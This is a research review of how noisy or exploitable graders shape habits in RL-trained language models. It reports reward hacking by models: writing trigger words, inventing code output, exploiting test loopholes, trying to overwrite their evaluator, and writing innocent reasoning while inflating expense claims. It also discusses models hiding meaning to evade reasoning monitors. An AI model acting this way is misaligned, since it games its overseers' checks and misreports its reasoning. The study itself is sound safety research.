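A grader in ordinary training is more likely to be unreliable than completely random. Two error rates describe it: the share of wrong answers that it rewards and the share of right answers that it rejects. If its mistakes are otherwise random, the difference it makes between right and wrong answers is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

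This is ΔP again, with "giving a right answer" as the action. If the grader flips a fixed share of its verdicts, both error rates are equal to that share:

| Verdicts flipped | Chance of reward if right | Chance of reward if wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Gupta and Joshi explain that the baseline removes the reward that right and wrong answers share, which leaves a learning signal multiplied by J. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. A positive J should therefore slow learning without changing its direction. If J is zero, the model should drift, and if J is negative, it should learn to give wrong answers.

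Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment in which Lv and others trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. With 50% of rewards reversed, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J is still 0.4, so the formula leaves out something about the model.

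It also leaves out how the errors are arranged. In an experiment by Plesner and others, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation score within two points of normal, while reversing 10% of individual answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Hard problems may be part of the reason. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, reversing the verdicts for the whole group gives every answer a point, and GRPO changes nothing when rewards are equal. But if each verdict separately has a 10% chance of being reversed, about 81% of such groups will contain at least one wrong answer that earns a point, and GRPO will reinforce everything in that answer. This accidental reinforcement is most common on problems the model rarely solves.

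A low J also makes it harder for training to average such accidents out. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the grader flips 40% of its verdicts at random. The push towards right answers is then a fifth of what it would be with an error-free grader, but accidental pushes on a useless phrase stay the same size. Because accidental pushes grow only with the square root of the number of answers, the model needs about 25 times as many answers before the useful push stands out as clearly as it would without the errors. This calculation assumes the phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers.

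### Habits that nobody has counted

Almost all of these studies measured accuracy, entropy or a behaviour that the researchers had picked in advance. Shao and colleagues, for example, tracked the use of Python because it was associated with right answers, and repetition because it was associated with wrong ones. Few of the studies looked for superstitions of Skinner's kind, which could include a recurring opening phrase, a redundant check or a habit of using numbered lists. Such a superstition would probably differ from run to run, and a test of accuracy would miss it if it did no harm.

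*Probe with Participation Trophies* stores answers in advance, a method that would suit a search for superstitions. Researchers could train many copies of one model on the same stored answers, with new coin tosses deciding the rewards for each copy, and then count how often each of thousands of phrases appears in each copy's writing. The copies should all shift in similar directions if training only amplifies priors. Adventitious reinforcement should instead make the copies differ, with a phrase becoming most common in those whose coin tosses happened to favour it.

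The effect of any one batch would be small. If half of 1,024 answers are rewarded at random, a phrase that appears in half of all answers will typically be about three percentage points more or less common in the rewarded answers than in the unrewarded ones. The researchers would therefore need many copies to distinguish phrases reinforced by chance from ordinary variation. They could then switch the copies to true rewards and measure how long the phrases last.

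## Language models trained with planted cues, faulty graders and denser feedback

Researchers who train a model on coin tosses can't know in advance which useless habits it might pick up, so they have trouble counting them. Other researchers plant a useless feature themselves. They choose a tag or a word, make it accompany or trigger reward, and measure how much the model's behaviour comes to depend on it.

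### A tag that set off web searches

Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual and 500 mathematics questions and rewarded only the final answer. In each run they added one tag to all the factual questions. One tag imitated a web page's index number, another was the word "REFERENCE", and another was an instruction to mark off the final answer in a format common in retrieval systems.

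The tags were redundant, since a factual question is recognisable without one. After training, the researchers put the same tags on mathematics questions, where a web search doesn't help, and compared the model's searches with and without the tags. They used problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Tag | Rise in searches on DeepMath, in points | Rise in searches on GSM8K, in points |
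|---|---|---|
| Web index number | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Answer format | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| "REFERENCE" | 7.7 | 20.1 |

In the most extreme case, the search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. These tags had changed the rate by at most 0.4 points before training, and they changed it by at most 1.8 points in models trained without tags, so training with the tag produced the habit.

The model had learned to search when it saw the tag, which worked throughout training, and it also searched on tagged mathematics questions, where searching didn't work. This behaviour did not arise in Skinner's way, though, because the training set contained no tagged mathematics questions, so no reward had ever followed a search on one. The maze agents that steered by their location made a similar mistake, but their own success had made their cue reliable, whereas here the experimenters made the tag reliable.

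It is unclear how much the needless searches reduced accuracy. With the web index tag, the model searched often, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, against 84.4% without the tag. With the answer-format tag, the search rate was only 9.5%, but accuracy was 81.6%, against 93.4% without the tag. Even if every search had turned a right answer into a wrong one, searching couldn't explain the whole 11.8-point loss, so the answer-format tag probably lowered accuracy in some other way too.

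### Why the habit formed for only one tool

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, putting tags that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, on the mathematics questions and looking for needless Python on factual ones. On questions like those in training, the notebook header lowered the use of Python by 0.3 points, and the word "CODE" raised it by 0.7. A line that normally opens Python scripts raised it by 5.2 points, but the same line raised it by 4.1 points in a model trained without tags.

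They attribute the difference to competence. During training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Both kinds of question therefore started with a similar reward rate, so scarce reward can't explain why only one habit formed. The model was learning to rely on a tool for the factual questions, and the tag could become a signal for using it, but training on the mathematics questions taught it little that a tag could trigger.

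To check whether the programming tags were just worse tags, the researchers swapped them, so that the programming tags accompanied factual questions and successful searches. Needless searches on mathematics questions rose by at most 3.5 points. The search-related tags, attached to mathematics questions, produced no meaningful rise in needless Python use either.

The search-related tags worked much better than the programming tags, even though the programming tags had accompanied factual questions just as consistently. This suggests that the effect depended on the tag already having something to do with searching, as well as on the number of pairings. Similarly, food on a timer brought out movements that pigeons were already inclined to make.

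The tag also had to be fairly reliable. Using the answer-format tag, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged training questions that went with searching:

| Share of tagged questions that went with searching | Rise in searches on DeepMath, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

They suspect a threshold between 80% and 70%, but leave open whether it holds for other tags or longer training. Each row is a single run, and the rise at 50% was larger than at 70%, so differences of a couple of points are probably noise. The drop from 11.7 to zero is too large to dismiss as noise, but a few more runs could easily move it. The table also concerns an unreliable cue, not intermittent reward. A model could be rewarded for every right answer and still see the tag on many questions where searching is pointless.

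These results all come from one model, trained for 30 steps of 64 questions, which is just under two passes through the training set. Each condition had one random seed. The competence explanation is based on two subjects that differ in many other ways. A stronger test would teach the model to use Python well and then repeat the experiment with the programming tags.

### Faults that a model can trigger

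A tag is part of the question, so the model can't produce it. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the grader instead, including some that the model could set off by writing a particular word. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. Both started at around 20% correct. After 500 steps, the models got these shares of new problems right:

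| What the grader did | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Marked every answer accurately | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passed a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passed wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passed anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passed anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

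Random errors mostly slowed learning, as expected while J stays above zero. Errors that a model could trigger did much more damage. The pattern held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo behaved similarly.

The two trigger words had such different effects because each came with its own way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that nobody ran and then invented its output. In one example, the model answered −33.05 when the correct answer was 79.637. Writing code this way had helped a different Qwen model with competition mathematics when its rewards were random, so the same habit can help or hurt depending on the task.

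Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a phrase, work out the advantage that an accurate grader would have given each one, and average the results. A positive value means that the phrase tends to occur in better answers than usual. They then ran 51 further training runs, each with a grader that passed anything containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of them show the range:

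| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over without answering. By contrast, the model rewarded for "Let me verify" stopped writing the phrase and learned arithmetic almost as if the grader were sound, even though every answer containing the phrase earned a point, right or wrong. This was probably because the phrase was rare. At 5.9%, it would appear in only about one in five groups of four answers, the group size in these experiments, while training kept strengthening right answers, most of which didn't contain it.

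Even a reliable reward has little effect on an action the learner rarely takes. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python", and the faulty grader did not harm it. Some faults are also hard to exploit fully. When the grader passed wrong answers of a certain length, usually fewer than 30% of the models' wrong answers passed.

Chance also affects how training turns out. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of grader errors describes an experiment in which five of ten runs against the same kind of AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Models found six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two.

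Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour training creates. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some think models mostly inherit their exploits from before reinforcement learning, while others think reinforcement learning amplifies them. The phrase experiments suggest that both are partly right, since training had little effect on a phrase unless it was fairly common at the start. Gupta and Joshi also describe eight models, two of which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. When six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of them began cheating within 100 steps.

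### A trigger that pays half the time

Egashira and colleagues also rewarded the trigger words only some of the time, which made the habit of using them harder to acquire. When the grader accepted 80% of wrong answers containing "python", accuracy no longer collapsed permanently. The Qwen run got worse at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. When the grader accepted 50% of them, neither model exploited the word, and training went almost as well as with an accurate grader.

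A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that answers with invented code are never right and earn a point only when the grader lets them through. If the grader passes 50% of them, a model that gets 20% of its sums right earns more from code, but arithmetic earns more once the model gets over 50% right. If the grader passes 80%, arithmetic earns more only once the model gets over 80% right, which is most of the way to Qwen's ceiling. If it passes 100%, arithmetic can never earn more than code.

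Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage. That can't be the whole reason, because conditional advantage depends only on the accurate grader's marks and doesn't change with how often the trigger earns reward. How much reward the trigger earns compared with honest work seems a better explanation. It also fits another finding in their survey. Some models that could overwrite the program evaluating them tried to do so, failed and gave up, then tried again later and succeeded. This happened most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

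Writing "Certainly" doesn't compete with arithmetic, because a model can write the word and still do the sum. If the word gets half of wrong answers accepted, it raises the chance of a point from 20% to 60% for a beginner, and from 85% to 92.5% for a model that has nearly mastered the task. The benefit shrinks as the model improves, but remains as long as it still gets some answers wrong.

None of these runs tests for the partial reinforcement extinction effect. To test for it, researchers would first need models that had fully acquired a trigger word under each schedule, which did not happen with "python" at 50%. They would then switch to an accurate grader and count how often each model still wrote the word.

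### After the false reward stops

While the grader still rewards "Certainly", a model that writes the word is exploiting the grader. The habit becomes a superstition if, after the grader is repaired, the model still writes the word more often than it would have without the earlier reward. Repairing the grader is therefore roughly the closest equivalent in language-model training to switching off the clock on Skinner's food hopper.

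Egashira and colleagues used an accurate grader on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. For "Certainly" and for the grader that accepted near misses, using the accurate grader on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy. For "python", preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps.

In most cases, however, the models kept using the trigger. The share of wrong answers that the faulty grader passed still rose to 100%, because the models learned to use the trigger and reason correctly in the same answer. Opening with "Certainly" made no difference to the reward on steps with the accurate grader, and it still earned reward on the other steps. Most developers would look at the accuracy score, which had recovered even though the models still used the trigger.

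Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, came closer to removing the reward completely. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks whose tests had loopholes, such as a readable file of expected outputs. In one run, they started with a model that had already learned to exploit the loopholes and trained it for 80 more steps while repairing the tasks. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% of attempts to zero within two steps.

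That figure understates the habit. Lu and colleagues count an attempt as cheating only if it passes the tests without solving the task. Repairing a test makes the cheat fail, so further attempts to use it aren't counted. On 120 separate tasks whose loopholes remained open, the model still cheated in 85.7% of attempts after the 80 steps. When repairs had started early, before cheating took hold, the rate on those tasks was zero.

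Cheating still worked on the 120 tasks. The model may have kept trying to cheat on every task, or it may have learned to cheat only where it could detect an open loophole. Counting the failed attempts on the repaired tasks would show which happened. The result also comes from a single run.

Schulz did count the habit itself. His yoked copies lost a fifth of a point each time they gave the old pair of answers. Over 64 updates they mostly stopped giving it, and in 58% of episodes they chose one particular pair that had no penalty. So a habit with a small penalty faded quickly, while "Certainly", which had none, stayed.

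Strong reward for one answer also did not make a model rigid. In all eight of Schulz's pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards, and had practised the rewarded answers almost without interruption, later learned a new task faster than its yoked twin. On two of the four answer patterns he tested, these copies started behind their twins but had overtaken them by the fourth update.

Learned behaviour can disappear even when it is useful. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model trained to extract answers from texts in Indian languages matched the reference answer exactly 32.0% of the time. After 20 steps of training on a different reward, given by an AI judge, the rate fell to 1.9%, even though the later scoring was more lenient. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that lost earlier abilities as they continued training on a fixed set of problems,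 apparently because their own changes kept altering what they practised.

These cases suggest that how long a habit goes unrewarded matters less for a language model than whether training discourages it. A different reward or a small penalty can remove a behaviour within tens of steps. An accurate grader that neither rewards nor penalises the behaviour may leave it unchanged, as the theory of GRPO predicts.

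A lost habit may also be easy to bring back, as it was with Skinner's hopping bird. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) taught networks an artificial grammar, then trained them on data that lacked some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using those rules, but for a while they could relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network could. That advantage vanished after long enough training. The experiment involved no rewards, so it is only loosely comparable to extinction, but it suggests that brief correction suppresses a habit without removing it, while longer correction may erase it.

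### A verbal tic that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case in a commercial product, in which the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins more and more. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for that personality tended to favour answers that mentioned these creatures.

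Mentioning goblins therefore increased the reward under the Nerdy instructions. But mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions, where this reward did not apply. That looks like a superstition in the strict sense, provided no other reward favoured the word there. It also resembles the needless searches, since a behaviour rewarded in one setting spread to another where it wasn't.

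OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it couldn't test whether removing the reward would extinguish the habit. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to limit the mentions.

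The case shows that a habit can persist in language models in a way it can't in pigeons. OpenAI trains later models to imitate some of its earlier models' answers, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A new model can pick up a habit from such examples without being rewarded for it.

Repairing a grader doesn't guarantee that models will stop exploiting it, either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that after a grading model was retrained using about 15,000 extra comparisons aimed at known exploits, the next model trained against it found mostly different exploits.

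### Does more feedback help, or better-aimed feedback?

Scoring only the final answer doesn't penalize needless searches, so one obvious remedy is to grade the searches too. Yang and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted half a point for each one that wasn't. A right answer with one needless search scored 0.5, and a right answer with two scored 0, the same as a wrong answer with no needless searches. In models trained this way, the tags raised searches on mathematics questions by at most 0.3 points, compared with up to 39.2 points without the penalty.

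Yang and colleagues describe this as a dense reward, but their formula adds the penalties to the score for the answer to give one total for the whole attempt. If the training program then gave every token the same advantage, as GRPO normally does, no decision received feedback of its own. The content of the feedback had certainly changed, since a needless search now lowered the total by half a point instead of leaving it unchanged.

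The accuracies reported for these models are for mathematics, where not searching is the right policy, so they don't show whether the models still searched for facts they needed. The penalty also prevented the habit by being part of training from the start, and these results don't show whether it would remove the habit from a model that already had it.

Step-by-step grading can fail badly when the grader checks for the wrong thing. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on competition problems using only scores from process reward models, which are trained to grade the steps of a solution. With one, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had settled on a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this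 problem step by step," which scored well because the grader checked for mistakes and the sentence contains none.

For the grader that preferred elaborate solutions, the researchers estimated how much of the improvement was style. They reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics and had the same grader score them again:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
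| After training, reworded | 0.472 |
| After training, as written | 0.641 |

The rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In earlier tests on ordinary solutions, rewording had hardly affected the scores of graders of this kind, so a check before training would have given little warning. The model had learned a writing style that did not improve the mathematics. This is exploitation by the strict definition, because the style did raise the reward from this grader. If the grader were later replaced with an accurate one, the style might persist as a superstition.

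Tiwari and colleagues reduced the step scores to one reward per answer, either the last step's score or the lowest, so these experiments don't count against dense feedback itself. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for another step grader, which cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16% when used as an outcome reward. They avoided the problem by consulting the step grader only when every answer in a group was wrong. This is a sensible compromise, because GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from those groups.

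Models can also exploit the way a solution is divided into steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that learned during training to give empty or nonsensical answers that its step grader scored highly. With a grader trained on different labels, the trivial answers disappeared, but the model put its entire solution into one long step, so the solution received a single score instead of one for each step.

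Rewarding good habits separately has a related weakness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, gives an example in which the reward was the sum of points for a right answer and points for desirable behaviours. By step 1,302 the total was still rising while accuracy fell. The book recommends giving the behaviour points only when the answer is right. A model then can't collect points for wrong answers, but it would still earn them for a pointless check in a right answer. A reward designed this way could strengthen accompanying behaviour more directly than an outcome reward does, because it gives points for specific behaviours whether or not they helped.

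To separate the effect of the amount of feedback from the effect of what it measures, researchers could vary both in the tagged-question experiment. One run would apply the necessity penalty to the whole attempt, and another would apply it only to the tokens of the needless call. Two more runs would do the same with a judge that scores how well-written a search query is. If the choice of measure matters, the models in both necessity runs should avoid needless searches. If density matters too, the model with targeted penalties should learn to do so sooner. Dividing an answer into smaller pieces narrows down the possible causes of each score, as the count of coincidences showed, but only if the score for a piece reflects whether that piece was useful.

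The densest feedback comes from a teacher model that supplies a target for every token. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, 20 steps of this training restored most of the lost skill at extracting answers. A measure of word overlap with the reference answers, which had fallen from 50.4 to 17.7, recovered to 47.1 with no reward for the task itself. The student's answers were still longer than the teacher's, so some of the wordiness from the previous round had survived. The targets also reflect what the teacher would write, which isn't always what helps, so if the teacher tends to write a useless sentence, the student is trained to reproduce each word of it.

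## Useless reasoning and false causal judgements in trained language models

Models trained with outcome reward often write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Some of that text may contribute nothing to the answer, even if nobody planted a tag or rewarded a trigger word. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares such text to vestigial organs, which remain in a species after they stop being useful.

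The hypothesis relies on outcome reward giving every token of a successful answer the same credit. Early in training, written steps may help the model reach the right answer, so reward strengthens them. Later, the model may learn to get the answer straight from the question. The steps then no longer increase the reward, but they don't reduce it either, so training puts no particular pressure on the model to drop them.

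This differs somewhat from Skinner's explanation, because the reward may have depended on the text at first. The text becomes a superstition only when the answer no longer depends on it. Other phrases may never have helped and just happened to appear in successful answers.

### The loan-application experiment

The essay's main example comes from an experiment by Arditi and others, who trained a model to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple rule that the model had to discover, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule, but its written reasoning discussed other things. The essay's author suggests this explanation:

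1. At first the model approves some Canadians by chance, perhaps after writing about their steady jobs.
2. These approvals earn reward, which strengthens both the decision and the remarks about jobs.
3. Over many applications, the network learns that approving Canadians pays. It may express this in its reasoning or use it only when it produces the answer.
4. Once the network uses nationality directly, mentioning it in the reasoning brings no extra reward, and writing about jobs loses none.

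If this is right, the trained model should still follow the rule when it can't write any reasoning. Arditi tested this by making the model's reply begin with its recommendation:

| Condition | Decisions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| Without reasoning, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Without reasoning, instructions asking only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The author concludes that the network can do most of the computation without the text, and thinks the drop came from the unfamiliar format. The format clearly had some effect, since changing the instructions recovered almost eight points. But the remaining drop is large. Assuming that guessing would follow the rule half the time, the model kept only 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing, so some of the reasoning may have been useful.

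Arditi and others also compared rules based on different attributes. Training usually made the model mention an attribute more if mentioning it had correlated with right answers before training, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. Suppose the rule is to approve people whose net income is negative. A model that mentions income will probably favour people with high incomes and lose reward, so it learns not to mention income. It may still leave income out after it has learned the rule, in which case its reasoning omits the real basis for its decisions.

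A commenter on the essay described a similar case. A model earned reward for larger expense claims but lost reward for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate its claims while writing innocent reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the commenter deleted the reasoning.

### Would a length penalty remove the useless text?

Another commenter doubted that much useless reasoning would survive if developers penalised length, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on problems like those it had trained on. The commenter noted that some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, had no length penalty and so learned to reason for too long.

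The essay's author agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but had already advised against it in a footnote. A model under pressure to be brief might learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, which would make its reasoning harder to monitor. The author also argued that leftover reasoning, like fossils, can be informative because it preserves traces of how the model used to reach its answers. With a length penalty, the loan model might write no reasoning at all.

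Neither of them had tested this, but even a small length penalty could work under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so magnifies small differences between answers that are otherwise equally good. Suppose each token lowers the reward by 0.0001 points and the model always solves the problem. If the standard deviation of answer length is about 100 tokens, a useless sentence of 20 tokens lowers an answer's advantage by about 0.2.

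A length penalty can also remove useful text. Suppose a 100-token check raises the chance of success by five percentage points, which adds 0.05 points to the expected reward, while the penalty subtracts 0.01. The model then gets a higher expected reward by keeping the check. If the penalty were ten times larger, it would subtract 0.1 points, and the model would do better by skipping the check.

### Measuring whether reasoning matters

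In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test more systematically whether outcome reward makes models depend on their written reasoning.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests how early the model settles on its answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer it originally gave. They then compare that probability with the one after the full reasoning:

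CIR = average over all cut-off points k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after the full text, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the probability is 95% from the first token onward, CIR is zero. If it is 10% for the first half of the text and 95% for the second half, CIR is about 0.31 with base-2 logarithms.

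The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning. After deleting any statement of the answer, the researchers give the reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't.

Yu and colleagues trained three small Qwen models and one Llama model with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, including matrix operations, ciphers and sudoku. None had previously had this kind of reward training. In the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer on those tasks was practically fixed before it began to reason.

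They also trained the model to answer the same puzzles without any reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model trained without reasoning was slightly more accurate, by about five percentage points on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. This is a fairer test than preventing a trained model from reasoning, because each model answers in the format it learned. It also shows that the model could learn the first group of tasks without written reasoning.

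In other tasks, reward training made the reasoning more important. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A small network probably can't solve such problems in one step, so it has to use the reasoning it writes.

These results support only part of the vestigial hypothesis, because they show that models can write reasoning they don't need, but not that it stays long. In the smallest Qwen model, tasks with low CIR tended to have shorter reasoning. By the end of training on one number puzzle, the Llama model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. The reward depended only on the answer, so useless text can apparently shrink even without a length penalty. It may have shrunk through chance drift, or because shorter text made formatting mistakes less likely.

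Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the Qwen model to imitate worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini before reward training began. They did this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero:

| Worked examples | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. The examples taught only the reasoning, not the final answers, so the model seems to have learned a method it could use.

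The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gains in SR remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the reasoning, so they didn't come only from copying the question. But rewarding CIR also rewards the model for being unsure of its answer until late in the text. A model could earn this reward by delaying an answer it could have given at once, and the reasoning would then affect the answer without improving it.

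### Why removal tests can mislead

Reasoning text that looks useless may help a model reach its answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) evaluated 14 models and found that some, including R1 and QwQ, often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave clear final answers. Cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold lowered accuracy by 53%. Models also produced more illegible text on harder questions, as one would expect if the text helped with difficult steps.

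But the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the strange words themselves carried information, because cutting the text at that point also removes any clear reasoning that came later and leaves the model fewer tokens in which to compute. It would help to separate these effects if a second test replaced only the strange passages with filler of the same length and its results were compared with those of the cut.

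An unfamiliar format can also make useless text look useful, as it may have done in the loan experiment. This problem affects CIR too, because forcing an early answer puts the model in an unusual situation. A low CIR is therefore more convincing than a high one. If the model gives the same answer even when forced to answer early, it probably didn't need the rest of the text.

Testing reasoning by removing parts of it can also make useful parts look useless. Suppose a model calculates a total in one line and repeats it in another. Deleting either line alone leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both makes the model fail. An experimenter who tested one line at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Similarly, a model may use its written steps when they are present but work out the answer another way when they are missing.

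*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that replacing the beginning of an agent's reasoning, or inserting a single suggestion of what to do, strongly changed which action the agent preferred. This shows that written reasoning can influence the agent, but not that the original text was helping. A remark like "the answer is probably 7" could mislead a model that would have done just as well with no remark as with its original one.

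Zhang's method returns to the point just before a sentence and lets the model continue with and without it. This avoids some of these problems, because the model can write something else in place of the missing sentence. But it measures only the sentence's effect on the current model, and a sentence that is useless now may have been essential earlier in training.

### Habits of released models

Outsiders can rarely trace a habit of a commercial model to a particular reward, because they can't see the training data. Unusually, OpenAI named the reward behind its models' goblin metaphors. It also reported that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

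OpenAI identified the reward by comparing answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". But the answers with those words may also have been more playful in other ways. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, mentioning goblins could have been an accompanying behaviour that contributed nothing to the score. OpenAI could test this by replacing each mention of a goblin with an ordinary comparison and rescoring the answers.

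Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this doesn't show that the model unlearned the habit, because users could no longer select the setting in which it was most common. The rise from one model to the next is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI changes many things between releases and later models can copy the habit from training examples. The training examples for GPT-5.5 overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins.

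A second experiment by Schulz suggests a control. Two copies of a model trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy received them after a particular sequence of answers, and the other after answers chosen without regard to their content. OpenAI could similarly train two copies on the same stored answers, one with the Nerdy scores and the other with those scores shuffled. If only the first copy began to mention goblins more often, the link between the scores and the answers would be responsible. Without such a control, OpenAI's evidence makes the Nerdy reward a very likely cause, but can't show how much of the habit it produced.

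According to an OpenAI account quoted by Jayjader, a forum commenter, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, and GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This was exploitation while the bug lasted, because the behavior earned reward. It is unclear from the quotation whether the habit outlasted the bug.

### Asking models to judge causes

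Researchers have tested language models' judgements about what is effective, rather than their behaviour, using the kind of zero-contingency task that produces illusions of control in people.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients. A typical list might show that 40% of the patients who took a pill recovered, as did 40% of those who didn't. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0.

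| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Prior knowledge can't fully explain the ratings. Some scenarios used real drugs that a model has good reason to consider effective, such as paracetamol for fever, but the ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases.

There are other reasons for caution. Carro and colleagues tested no people on the same task, and they acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers such as 0. They also included no treatments that worked, so their results can't distinguish a model that would rate every treatment 40 from one that would rate useless treatments 40 and effective ones 90. The second model would be using the scale badly but would still be sensitive to contingency. The models tested also date from 2024, and newer ones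 have long surpassed them.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine models, including GPT-5.2, with people. In one task, 18 of 26 statements about a large community described good behaviour, as did 9 of 13 about a small one. The proportions were the same, but people chose a teammate from the small community 46% of the time, compared with 15% for the models on average and 12% for GPT-5.2. The gap was smaller in a similar choice between two companies, where people chose the smaller one 40% of the time and the models 31%.

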